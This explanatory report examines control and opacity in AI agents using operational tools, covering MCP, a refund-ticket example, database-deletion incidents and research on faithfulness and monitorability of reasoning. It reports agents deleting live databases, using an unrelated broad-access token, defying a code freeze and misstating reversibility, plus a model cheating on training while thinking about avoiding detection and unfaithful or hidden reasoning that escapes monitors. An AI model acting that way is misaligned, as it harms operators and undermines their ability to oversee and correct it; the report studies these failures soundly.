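# Control and opacity in AI agents that act through operational tools

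## How an AI agent acts through operational tools

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text, and its output is also text. It can act only because other software reads that text and carries out the requests in it. When that software is a database, a cloud service, a payment system or a mail server, the agent is working through operational tools. The agent's effects are the results of its actions, including its mistakes: data altered or disclosed, money moved, messages sent.

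Language models have used external tools for only a few years. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) traces the technique to a handful of research systems. MRKL used a language model to pass parts of a problem to specialised modules. Toolformer trained a model to decide when to call a calculator or a search engine. ReAct had a model alternate between reasoning in words and acting on its surroundings, which is still roughly how agents work.

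Agents are attractive because the operator, the person or organisation that sets the agent to work, can give it a goal instead of a list of steps. But this makes it hard to see why the agent took one step rather than another, and hard to be sure that its effects will stay within the limits the operator had in mind.

An online shop with 400 open refund tickets might ask an agent to clear them, giving it one tool to read orders, one to issue refunds and one to e-mail customers. Any clerk could do this routine work, so the example is a fair test of what changes when an agent does it.

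### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents have broadly similar loops, though the details differ.

An ordinary program called the harness combines the manager's instruction with standing instructions from the developer, a description of each tool, and some facts about the surroundings (in Codex, for instance, the current folder and the folders the agent may write to). The combined text is called the context, and the model uses it to choose what to do. Codex labels each piece of the context with a role, such as developer or user, which indicates how much weight the model should give that piece. These roles guide the model but do not bind it in the way that a line of code binds a program.

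The model then responds, often starting with written reasoning before it acts, which researchers also call its chain of thought. It then produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run one operation with given arguments. For a tool call, the harness runs the operation, adds the result to the context and sends the full context back to the model, which may request another operation. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same arrangement for the company's Claude models, in which the model "never runs anything on its own". The agent's decision chain is the path from instruction through interpretation, choice, execution and result to the next choice.

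The loop normally stops and returns control to the user when the model writes a message without calling a tool. Bolin's example is a message that the agent has added the file the user asked for. The basic loop doesn't check whether this message is true, though a developer can add such a check.

One instruction can set off hundreds of tool calls, and each leaves its request and result in the context. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a long job eventually runs out of room. The harness usually handles this through compaction, which replaces the earlier context with something shorter. Early versions of Codex replaced it with a plain-language summary. The newer method includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the conversation but that the user cannot read. Codex treats the model's reasoning similarly, returning a readable summary with an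 encrypted original. So if the refund agent learns at ticket 12 that the shop makes an exception for gift orders, by ticket 300 it has only what compaction kept of that exception, and the manager may be unable to check what that was.

### A tool call and the protocol that carries it

A request for a refund might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "payment": "pay_7Q2", "amount": 1800 }
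}
```

The model can write this call because its context includes a definition of the tool, which contains a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. The model never sees the code behind the definition. Anthropic states that Claude receives only the schema and the returned result. If the refund tool also cancels the customer's subscription and the description doesn't mention it, the model can't learn this before calling the tool. The result might reveal it, but by then the subscription has already been cancelled.

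Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. According to WorkOS's *Everything your team needs to know about MCP in 2026*, Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 and gave it to a body under the Linux Foundation a year later. When the project released a new version in July 2026, it reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

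The protocol divides the work among a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application that runs the agent and holds the conversation. A server is a program that offers a set of tools, such as the shop's order database, and the host creates one client to talk to each server. The client requests the server's list of tools, and the host gives that list to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the request and returns the answer. Model Context Protocol explains that, by design, a server cannot read the whole conversation. This is good for privacy, but it also means that the refund server receives a payment number and a sum without the complaint that led to them, so it has no way to check whether the refund makes sense.

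Since the July version, the protocol also keeps no memory between requests. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool calls, gives the example of a shopping basket. The server creates the basket and returns an identifier, which the model has to copy into every later call. The model is now partly responsible for keeping track of which basket is which, a job that conventional software does silently and reliably.

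Errors also go back to the model. Under the specification, if a date is in the wrong format or a request breaks a business rule, the client should show the model the error so that it can adjust the arguments and try again. A conventional program stops at an error or follows a branch that a programmer wrote beforehand, whereas an agent receives the error as more context and chooses what to do next.

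Each request also needs a credential, which is proof that the caller may do what it asks. The credential usually belongs to someone else. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client obtains an access token and makes requests "on behalf of a resource owner", the person or company whose account it is. The token's scopes limit it to certain kinds of operation, such as reading files but not writing them. A server that runs locally on the operator's machine takes its credentials from the environment instead, and the protocol makes authorization optional. According to the payment company Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a user can sign in and let the agent act through the user's own account, or the business can issue the agent a separate key with only the permissions it needs. Stripe gave customers until the end of November 2026 to stop connecting agents with full-access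 keys, which suggests that some had been doing so.

### Kinds of tool

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 publicly available MCP tools for the UK AI Security Institute and sorted them by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The direction is clear enough, but "use" means downloads of the software, not calls to it, so the figures may show what developers are trying out better than what businesses run every day. Software development also accounts for about 90% of the downloads.

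The action tools include ones that edit files, run code, send e-mail, administer a company's shared documents, trade on financial markets and transfer cryptocurrency. Some do a single thing. Others, which Stein classes as general-purpose, give the agent a web browser, a mouse pointer or a command line, so it can do most of what a person could do at the same computer. General-purpose tools make up 14% of the published tools and 45% of the downloads. These figures cover tools for reading as well as for acting.

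An agent's authority is the full set of effects it can bring about with the access it has. General tools make this authority easy to underestimate because a short list of tools can cover many permissions, which are rules that each allow one kind of operation on one kind of resource. For example, an agent can use the data-writing tool in Stripe's server to create a coupon, void an invoice or cancel a subscription. It can also create a refund, though Stripe marks that operation as needing human confirmation. An agent's tools are also not all subject to the same restrictions. Codex restricts the files and network connections that its own command-line tool can reach, but Bolin notes that this restriction does not extend to tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

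### The difference from ordinary automation

Shops automated refunds long before language models existed. A conventional program might issue a refund if the warehouse has logged the return and the sum is under 50 dollars, and otherwise send the ticket to a person. Someone who reads the code can see these conditions and test each one before the program handles any money.

Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, note that earlier automated systems such as trading bots and advertising platforms also learned from feedback and remembered past transactions. But designers fixed in advance what those systems could do, so an observer could list most of the permitted actions and ways of failing at design time. Tang and Saadé argue that nobody can complete such a list for an agent. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, locate the difference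 in control flow, the order in which a program does things. A conventional system's control flow is written in code, separate from the data it handles, while an agent generates its control flow as it runs, from a context that contains both the operator's instructions and whatever the agent has read.

Many products sold as agents, however, are closer to what Anthropic calls workflows, in which code fixes the path and the model only fills in certain steps. The shop could build its system that way, with a program that reads each ticket, uses the model to determine whether the goods arrived damaged, and applies the rule itself. An agent's tools also affect how much of its behavior a reviewer can list in advance. If it has three narrow tools, the reviewer can list the operations (read an order, issue a refund, send an e-mail), but not which order it will handle, how much it will refund, what it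 will write, or the sequence of its actions. If the same agent has a command line, even the list of operations has no obvious end.

The shop can therefore still review the code of the harness and the tools to learn what the agent could do, but no file specifies what the agent will do with a particular ticket.

### One ticket

Suppose ticket 212 comes from a customer who bought two mugs at 18 dollars each and paid 5 dollars for postage. One mug arrived broken, and she wants her money back for it. The right outcome is a refund of 18 dollars and a polite e-mail.

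1. The manager has told the agent to clear the queue in line with the returns policy. "Clear" might mean decide each claim, or it might mean pay it. The policy covers breakages but does not mention postage. The agent will settle both points somehow, probably without asking.

2. The harness assembles the context: the instruction, the policy, the tool definitions, the new ticket, and what remains of the 211 tickets before it. Compaction may have dropped something that matters. The ticket is also text from an outsider, and a model can take text it reads for an instruction, a problem known as prompt injection.

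3. The agent looks up the order. The customer has ordered twice this month, and if the agent picks the wrong order, everything after that can be perfectly consistent and still wrong.

4. In its written reasoning the model works out what it owes her. "My money back" could turn into the price of both mugs.

5. The model writes the tool call. Payment services commonly count in the smallest unit of a currency; Stripe's *Refunds* gives the amount as a whole number of cents. A model that writes 18 where it needs 1800 sends the customer eighteen cents. Leaving the sum out can be worse. In the payment interface that *Create a Refund* documents, a request without an amount refunds the whole payment, so she would get 41 dollars.

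6. The harness runs the call and the money moves, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees a failure and tries again. Fungies' *Refund order payment*, the documentation of another payment interface, warns about this case. Unless the caller attaches a fixed key to the request, the service derives one partly from how much of the order it has already refunded. The first refund has changed that, so the retry looks like a new request and the customer can be paid twice.

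7. The agent e-mails the customer and turns to ticket 213. Its reading of ticket 212 stays in the context, where it may serve as a precedent.

The software would catch some of these mistakes. Stripe returns an error if the charge has already been refunded or the identifier is invalid. But it accepts a valid identifier from the wrong order, or a wrong amount that doesn't exceed what the customer paid, because the credential is valid and the request is properly formed. At the end of the run, the manager gets the same message that the agent has cleared all 400 tickets, whether or not ticket 212 went wrong.

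A more careful agent might have avoided these mistakes, but the shop needs to know how far it can count on that. This depends on whether the agent knows what its action does, whether anyone can see why it chose that action, and whether the shop can keep the agent's effects within limits and stop or correct it in time when it goes wrong.

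## Whether the agent understands what its actions do

"Understanding" can mean at least four things when an agent issues a refund. The agent may be able to predict whose money will move, which records will change and what else will follow. It may know which system the call will reach, such as the live payment account or a test copy. It may know what the operator has authorised. And it may use what it knows when it acts, which is different from being able to state it when asked.

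An agent can have any of these without the others. Suppose the shop's agent can describe exactly what a refund of 1800 cents does, but believes it is working in a practice copy with invented customers when the account is live. It will wrongly expect this refund to affect no real customer. (Anthropic found a similar mistake in its own incidents, where Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet.) The agent might instead know the account is live, but not that the refund tool also cancels the customer's subscription. It might know that the policy lets it refund only the broken mug, then refund the whole order by leaving out the amount. It might answer every question about the policy correctly and still repeat at ticket 212 what it did at ticket 211. And an agent that carefully applies everything it knows will still make mistakes if its copy of the policy is a year out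 of date.

### The philosophical dispute

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a program can understand anything. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined an English speaker who answers questions written in Chinese by matching the shapes of the characters against a rulebook. Readers outside think a native speaker wrote the answers, but the English speaker has no idea what the conversation is about. Computers also handle symbols by their form, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

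*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes a related argument about language models. It holds that meaning connects words to something outside language, such as what a speaker is trying to bring about, and that a system that learns only from text is never exposed to that connection. Its example is an octopus that listens in on the cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. The octopus can manage small talk, but when one islander reports a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't give useful advice because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

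Termites build elaborate mounds without understanding what they are building, which Daniel Dennett called competence without comprehension. He thought that comprehension grows out of many such competences and comes in degrees. Functional accounts of the mind go further. On these accounts, a model understands refunds at least to the extent that its internal states reliably play the role understanding plays in people, such as predicting what a refund will change and adjusting its actions accordingly. Searle would reply that the man with the rulebook could pass every test of these abilities and still understand nothing.

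Many of these questions don't need to be settled to control an agent. Two agents that make the same tool calls in every situation have the same effect on the shop's balance, whether or not either understands, in Searle's sense, what "refund" means, has experiences, or deserves blame.

Two parts of the dispute do matter. Bender and Koller's argument suggests that a system trained on text will do well in situations the text covers and badly in situations that depart from it, which experiments can test. An agent is not quite like their octopus, since it sees a result after every call and developers train models on such results as well as on text. Dennett's phrase also points to a mistake that operators can easily make. In people, explaining a task and noticing errors in it usually go together, so a clerk who explains the returns policy clearly will probably also notice when she has opened the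 wrong account. A manager who reads an equally clear explanation from an agent has much weaker grounds for expecting the same.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depend on. Most of the public detail comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day.

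The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume (the unit of storage that holds a database) at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. It needed an access token for Railway's software and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it carried authority over the whole account.

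The agent then made a single call, which Railway's software carried out without requiring confirmation. Nine seconds later the live data was gone, along with the backups stored in the same volume. The next morning people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began to rebuild the rest from payment histories, calendars and e-mails.

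*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account of Railway's side, agrees with Crane about the token, the call and the immediate deletion. It adds that Railway keeps further backups off-site and recovered all the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane confirmed the recovery. Crane and Railway still disagree about whether Railway offered narrower tokens. The account of the agent's task, its instructions and the steps before the call comes from Crane, who was in open dispute with both suppliers when he wrote it.

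Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) reprints the reply, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked. A model writes such an explanation after the event, and it need not reflect what determined the action. But other evidence supports this one. The call identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which didn't show whether the volume was live. And deleting a live database would be an absurd way to repair a credential in a test copy, while deleting a test volume would only be rash. So the agent knew that its call would delete a volume, but it probably didn't know which system's data would be lost.

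The PocketOS agent could have found out more before it acted. In Railway's support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), about a volume another customer lost eleven days earlier, an employee quotes the documentation for this call as warning that it "will permanently delete the volume and all its data". By its own account, the PocketOS agent hadn't read the documentation on how volumes work across environments.

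This can't be the whole explanation, though. Even if the volume had held only test data, as the agent guessed, the agent would still have deleted something nobody had asked it to delete. Its instructions told it never to run destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and the call to Railway was not a git command, so on a literal reading the rule didn't apply. But any sensible reader would extend the rule to something worse, and the agent did so itself as soon as Crane questioned it, though not before it made the call.

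The security vendors Alger interviewed disagree about how to describe what the agent did. Nicole Carignan of Darktrace says that it intentionally disregarded its instructions, while Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio says that it "guessed wrong with root access" (full authority over the system). The second description needs fewer assumptions about the agent's motives. Neither vendor is neutral, since both sell security products. Anthropic had already reported the tendency in February, describing an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" in its tests of Opus 4.6.

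In July 2025, Fortune reported, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing. The agent then told him that he could not roll the database back, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. The agent had failed to follow an explicit instruction and was also wrong about whether its own action could be reversed. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, and the company began to separate development databases from production ones automatically.

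### Experiments on predicting effects

Incidents like these come to light because something went wrong, so they can't show how often agents correctly predict the effects of their actions. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *World of Workflows*, using a simulated company built on ServiceNow, a widely used system for managing a firm's equipment, staff requests and faults. The system contained 55 workflows and more than 4,000 business rules, which the agents could not see and which run automatically when certain records change.

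In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee whose security clearance is high enough for both. The first assignment gives her more than three items, so a hidden workflow lowers her clearance by one level. This triggers another workflow, which removes any equipment that now exceeds her clearance. Each of the agent's calls returns a success message. Such chains can get long. In another example from the paper, one operation on a fault record led to 88 recorded changes across four tables.

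Gupta and colleagues asked models to predict the changes that a call would make, and scored each answer by its overlap with the actual changes:

score = (changes both predicted and actual) / (changes predicted, actual or both)

A model that correctly names two changes out of ten, and adds no wrong ones, scores 20%. The models tested, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored under 30%. They did no better on the reverse problem of working out which call had produced a given set of changes.

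Agents also attempted 50 longer tasks. When they saw only the ordinary results of their calls, they reached the goal in 22 to 38% of tasks, depending on the model, but did so without breaking a rule in only 2 to 8%. When they also saw a log of every database change, they reached the goal in 32 to 58% of tasks and did so without breaking a rule in 14 to 30%. A single task is 2% of the total, so the differences between models mean little, but every model reached the goal much more often than it did so without breaking a rule.

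The agents' failures are partly due to missing information rather than poor understanding. No one could foresee the effects of a workflow they hadn't been told about, and a new employee would make the same mistakes. The scoring is also strict, because a predicted change has to match exactly. Gupta and colleagues attribute 73.5% of errors to models confusing a readable name with the database's identifier, and a model that makes this mistake may have a fair idea of what will happen and still score nothing. But the agents could see every consequence of each call in the logs as it occurred, and most of the tasks still ended in failure or a broken rule.

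Models do better in environments that their training covers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) examined agents working at a command line, where a user types commands and reads the replies. When a model wrote down what it expected a command to return, it was right 69.9% of the time, and 78.3% after further training on how such environments respond. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because this one accepted any prediction with the right meaning and left out turns where the model predicted nothing. Still, the contrast roughly fits Bender and Koller's argument, since decades of public manuals describe the command line, while a firm's own workflows may appear in no public text. The refund agent will probably predict the results of Stripe's standard operations better than those of whatever the shop has built on top of them.

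### Knowing a risk and acting on it

Better prediction helps only if the agent uses it. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models in three ways on 328 simulated runs in which an agent had done something risky. When given a general description of the situation, such as an agent deleting files to free up space without checking whether they mattered, and asked whether it was risky, models said yes more than 98% of the time. When shown the full record of the run, they recognised the risk in 60 to 88% of cases. When placed in the same run just before the risky step and left to continue, they produced completely safe continuations only 5 to 26% of the time.

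These figures exaggerate the gap. The researchers chose runs in which agents had already gone wrong, so the last figure doesn't measure how agents behave in ordinary work. The right answer to the first two questions was always yes, so a model that called everything risky would have scored perfectly. Safe continuations rose from 18% to 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 9% to 54% for GPT-4o when the researchers added safety guidelines to the instructions, and neither objection undermines that result. The guidelines didn't give the models new facts about the tools. It seems that the models already had much of the relevant knowledge and that a reminder led them to use it.

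The models in that study are old, and newer ones do much better on a comparable test. Anthropic places a model partway through a difficult task in a simulated production system, under time pressure and with no human to consult, and checks whether it does something destructive or gives up too easily. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 failed 8.2% and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, failed 0.8%. In its own report, Anthropic divides the Mythos Preview figure into 0.3% destructive actions and 0.5% ineffective ones.

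That is a large improvement, and anyone who argues that agents are inherently reckless has to account for it. But another model simulated the tools' replies, and outside testers found that an early version of Mythos Preview could tell test records from records of real use with 78% accuracy when asked. It may therefore have been more careful in the simulation than it would be in a real company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the underlying model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Analyses of its internal activity indicate that it is "aware" the actions are transgressive while it carries them out. If that is right, explaining the rules more clearly won't remove these cases, because the model already knows the actions are transgressive.

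### Whether agents ask when unsure

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask when they are unsure about an action, such as which database to delete. They used 69 routine software operations jobs, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they named its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared production system. For each job, the system and the one safe action that counted as correct stayed the same. The agents worked without human confirmation, and a program compared the state of the system before and after.

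When the instruction named the target exactly, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. When the target was vaguest, with several objects that could be "the old one", this fell to 8.6%, and the agent changed something it shouldn't have touched in 75.1% of runs. Across all versions, agents went beyond what the user wanted in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the combination of model and harness, or 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs.

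Higher stakes barely changed how often agents acted, from 65.5% of runs where a mistake would stay contained to 64.0% where it would affect a shared production system. But agents did ask more questions as the target became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent a specific question to ask, such as which branch is meant, whereas danger alone doesn't show what information is missing.

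The agents asked in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending partly on the harness. The same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs inside Codex and in 10.5% inside another harness, OpenCode. Two of the three models were small and cheap, and stronger ones might do better, although *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, found a similar weakness in frontier models. Its tasks contain gaps and contradictions that appear only after work begins. No model regained more than a fraction of its performance with complete information. Some agents held a wrong belief and never noticed the gap, while others detected the uncertainty and made the mistake anyway.

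Developers can train agents to ask clarifying questions. *HiL-Bench* reports that a mid-sized model learned to ask better questions and so completed more tasks, and that the improvement carried over to a different kind of work. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) was right about whether to ask in roughly 84% of cases. It asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague requests, and at that rate the shop's agent would still guess on roughly one vague ticket in seven.

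*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarifying unclear goals would raise the share of work that agents complete by about 15 percentage points, but would do little to reduce their violations of constraints. A manager who answers an agent's questions about what "clear the queue" means can expect more finished tickets, but the agent may still violate the returns policy.

### The comparison with people

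People make these mistakes too. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted its production database thinking he was on a different server, and Ji and colleagues modelled some of their tasks on that accident. He was good at his job and understood what a database was. One reply is therefore that PocketOS doesn't show that agents lack understanding, just as his mistake doesn't show that people lack it.

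This is correct about single mistakes, and it may be correct about how often they happen. None of the experiments above gave the same tasks to people, so they can't show that agents do worse. An agent that takes a destructive action in 0.3% of difficult cases might do better than a tired engineer.

However, a similar error rate isn't enough to show that a company can trust an agent as it would trust a capable employee, which is often what people who make this reply want to conclude. The precautions companies take with employees assume that people slow down when the stakes are high, can often tell when they are out of their depth, and remember their disasters. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested acted about as readily on shared production systems as on contained ones. The frontier models in *HiL-Bench* were poor at judging when they needed help. An engineer who has deleted a production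 database will probably check the server name for the rest of his career, but an agent's next run starts from the same model, with only the memory the harness supplies. Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. That is plausible, but it is an opinion rather than a measurement, and it comes from a company that had reason to blame the agent.

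Human and agent mistakes also combine. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes how a Claude Code agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a teaching site run by Alexey Grigorev, while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Grigorev concluded that he had relied on the agent too much and had removed the last safety check by letting it run the commands that destroy infrastructure. He then kept more backups in more places, tested every day that he could restore them, and turned on deletion protection. None of these measures depends on the agent knowing what it is about to delete.

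## Why the reasons for an action are hard to see

Suppose the shop's agent refunds $41 on ticket 212 instead of $18. The manager can easily find out what happened, because the payment service recorded the refund and the harness recorded the tool call that requested it. Finding out why is much harder. The agent may have misread "my money back", treated ticket 211 as a precedent, lost a line of the returns policy in compaction, or not known that a call without an amount refunds the whole payment. All of these mistakes could produce the same tool call, but each needs a different fix.

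The manager could look for the reason in the model's internal computation, its written reasoning, its context, the tools it called or the log of the run, but each of these leaves something out.

### Internal computation

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It chooses each token by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through many layers of calculation. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, can record every activation, but nothing labels what the activations represent. A business that uses a closed model through the developer's servers can't see the activations at all.

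Interpretability researchers try to work out what activations represent. Their strongest test is intervention, in which they change part of the computation and see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an example in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers' map of the computation indicated that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento".

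This is close to the best explanation anyone can give of a single output, and it took a lot of work for one short question. The researchers drew the map using a second model, which they had trained to imitate the first with more readable parts. The map therefore describes the imitation, although the California test on the original model gives some assurance that the two work alike. Šekrst and Geld accept the method in principle but argue that it doesn't scale to a model in everyday use.

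Newer tools take less work and provide weaker evidence. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a few features, which a person or another model then labels by looking at the text that activates them. A natural language autoencoder produces English directly. One copy of the model turns an activation into a few phrases, a second copy turns the phrases back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, this tool revealed that Claude Mythos Preview was thinking about how to avoid detection when it cheated on a training task.

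A reading like that is a useful lead, but the training checks only that the second copy can rebuild the activation from the phrases, not that the phrases are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment in which researchers started an autoencoder for a small open model on deliberately implausible statements. It rebuilt activations almost as accurately as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A good reconstruction score is therefore little reason to think a reading is right. The experiment doesn't show that normal autoencoders' readings are mostly wrong, because those autoencoders start from plausible summaries.

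Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether such tools help to explain ordinary behavior. They collected unexpected things that models had done and had another model predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behavior. The predictor did no better with a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) than with the transcript alone. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behavior but rarely connected them. The natural language autoencoder stated the connection for only 0.6% of the changes that made a difference.

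The same kinds of tool have helped to find quirks that researchers deliberately trained into models. The test was also limited, since its main models were fairly small and the predictor could read activations but not intervene on them. As of late 2026, reading a model's activations can suggest what the model was representing when it acted, and intervening on them can sometimes confirm that the representation affected the action, but no one can routinely extract the full reason for a single refund.

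### Written reasoning and the hint test

Operators often don't see a model's original written reasoning, though it seems the obvious place to look for the reason for an action because it comes before the action and is relatively easy to read. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the raw text, the summary that a provider may release instead, and the explanation that appears on the user's screen. A summary can leave out hesitations and corrections that would have shown the model was unsure, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

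Even the raw text may omit what determined the action. Researchers test its faithfulness by planting a hint in a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". They compare the model's answers with and without the hint, and if the hint changed the answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. A model might answer C without the hint and B with it, then write a page on the merits of B without mentioning the professor.

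Miles Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). The models often justified their answers with plausible arguments that omitted the real influence. Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with newer models that reason at length before answering. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that those models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, scored as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. It also compares the reasoning of open-weight models with their final answers. When only one mentions the hint, it is almost always the reasoning, so a manager who reads only the agent's final message sees even less.

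The problem persists in much stronger models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes tests in which a second model tries to detect whether a planted change influenced Astra's behavior. On health questions that came with a patient's opinion, and in tests of destructive actions, the change shifted what Astra did, while its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. Longer reasoning didn't remove the gap between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's final answers to the health questions acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did.

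The hint test is narrow, however. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that a model that rarely mentions hints shows a pattern of unfaithful reasoning, but one that always mentions them could still be leaving out other causes. The test also relies on researchers knowing what they planted, so it can't be applied to ticket 212, where nobody planted anything.

Researchers also test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake or rewording it. If the answer doesn't change, the model probably wasn't relying on that text. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A faithfulness score from exam questions is therefore a poor guide to how faithfully the same model explains the refunds it issues.

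Models can also do useful work that they don't write down. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) made 13 models answer without written reasoning, but inserted a fixed string of irrelevant tokens, such as a list of animals, before the answer. Many models became more accurate, by up to 13 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 also satisfied a hidden arithmetic condition without getting worse at its main task. An observer would have seen only the irrelevant tokens before the answer, with no record of the work that produced it.

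The problems were simple and artificial, and Baherwani and colleagues don't claim that a model could use the trick to get past a monitor in realistic conditions. In one experiment, the benefit remained even when the inserted tokens had no access to the question, so some of it may not come from hidden reasoning about the problem.

### Monitoring without full faithfulness

Many researchers reply that written reasoning doesn't have to be fully faithful to be useful. If an agent writes that it will delete a volume to clear an error, a monitor (a person or a second model that watches the run) can stop it, even if that sentence leaves out some of the reasons for the decision. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that monitoring reasoning for signs of intended misbehavior will miss some cases, as every known oversight method does, but is promising enough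 to protect. They also argue that models often have to work through hard problems in writing, which would make the text part of the computation.

The property that matters on this view is monitorability, the degree to which a monitor can identify something specific about a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. OpenAI measures it with a score that rewards a monitor both for catching real cases and for clearing innocent ones:

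score = (share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

In the tests of Astra, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only the actions, and they generally did better still when the reasoning was longer. The scoring gave zero to a monitor that flagged everything. The same tests found reasoning that was not fully faithful, so the results are good evidence that reasoning can help a monitor even when it is not fully faithful.

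Monitorability and faithfulness can each occur without the other, though. Li and colleagues found that a monitor could correctly identify the answers that an appeal to authority had changed, although seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. A rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well, so the reasoning may have added nothing. In their other study, three OpenAI models judged analyses of possible security flaws in code, and could see the code, the reasoning, the answer and even the reference answer. For one model's analyses, the judges gave exactly the right verdict 42% of the time, while always replying "correct" would have scored 53%. Across three models, they rejected only 4 of the 34 wrong analyses.

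Modest evidence from that study suggests that the written reasoning had some connection to the model's computation, even though the monitors failed to judge it. When the researchers suppressed an internal signal associated with one reasoning step, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random changes. A company that wants to rely on a monitor therefore has to test it on the failures the company cares about, even when a faithfulness result is good.

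*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sorts the ways monitoring can fail into missing information, text that is too hard to understand, and mistakes by the monitor. The judges of the security analyses made mistakes of this last kind, because they misjudged text they could read. Models' reasoning is also getting slightly harder to understand, since Anthropic describes the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Missing information is the most serious problem, because a better monitor can't recover what the model never wrote.

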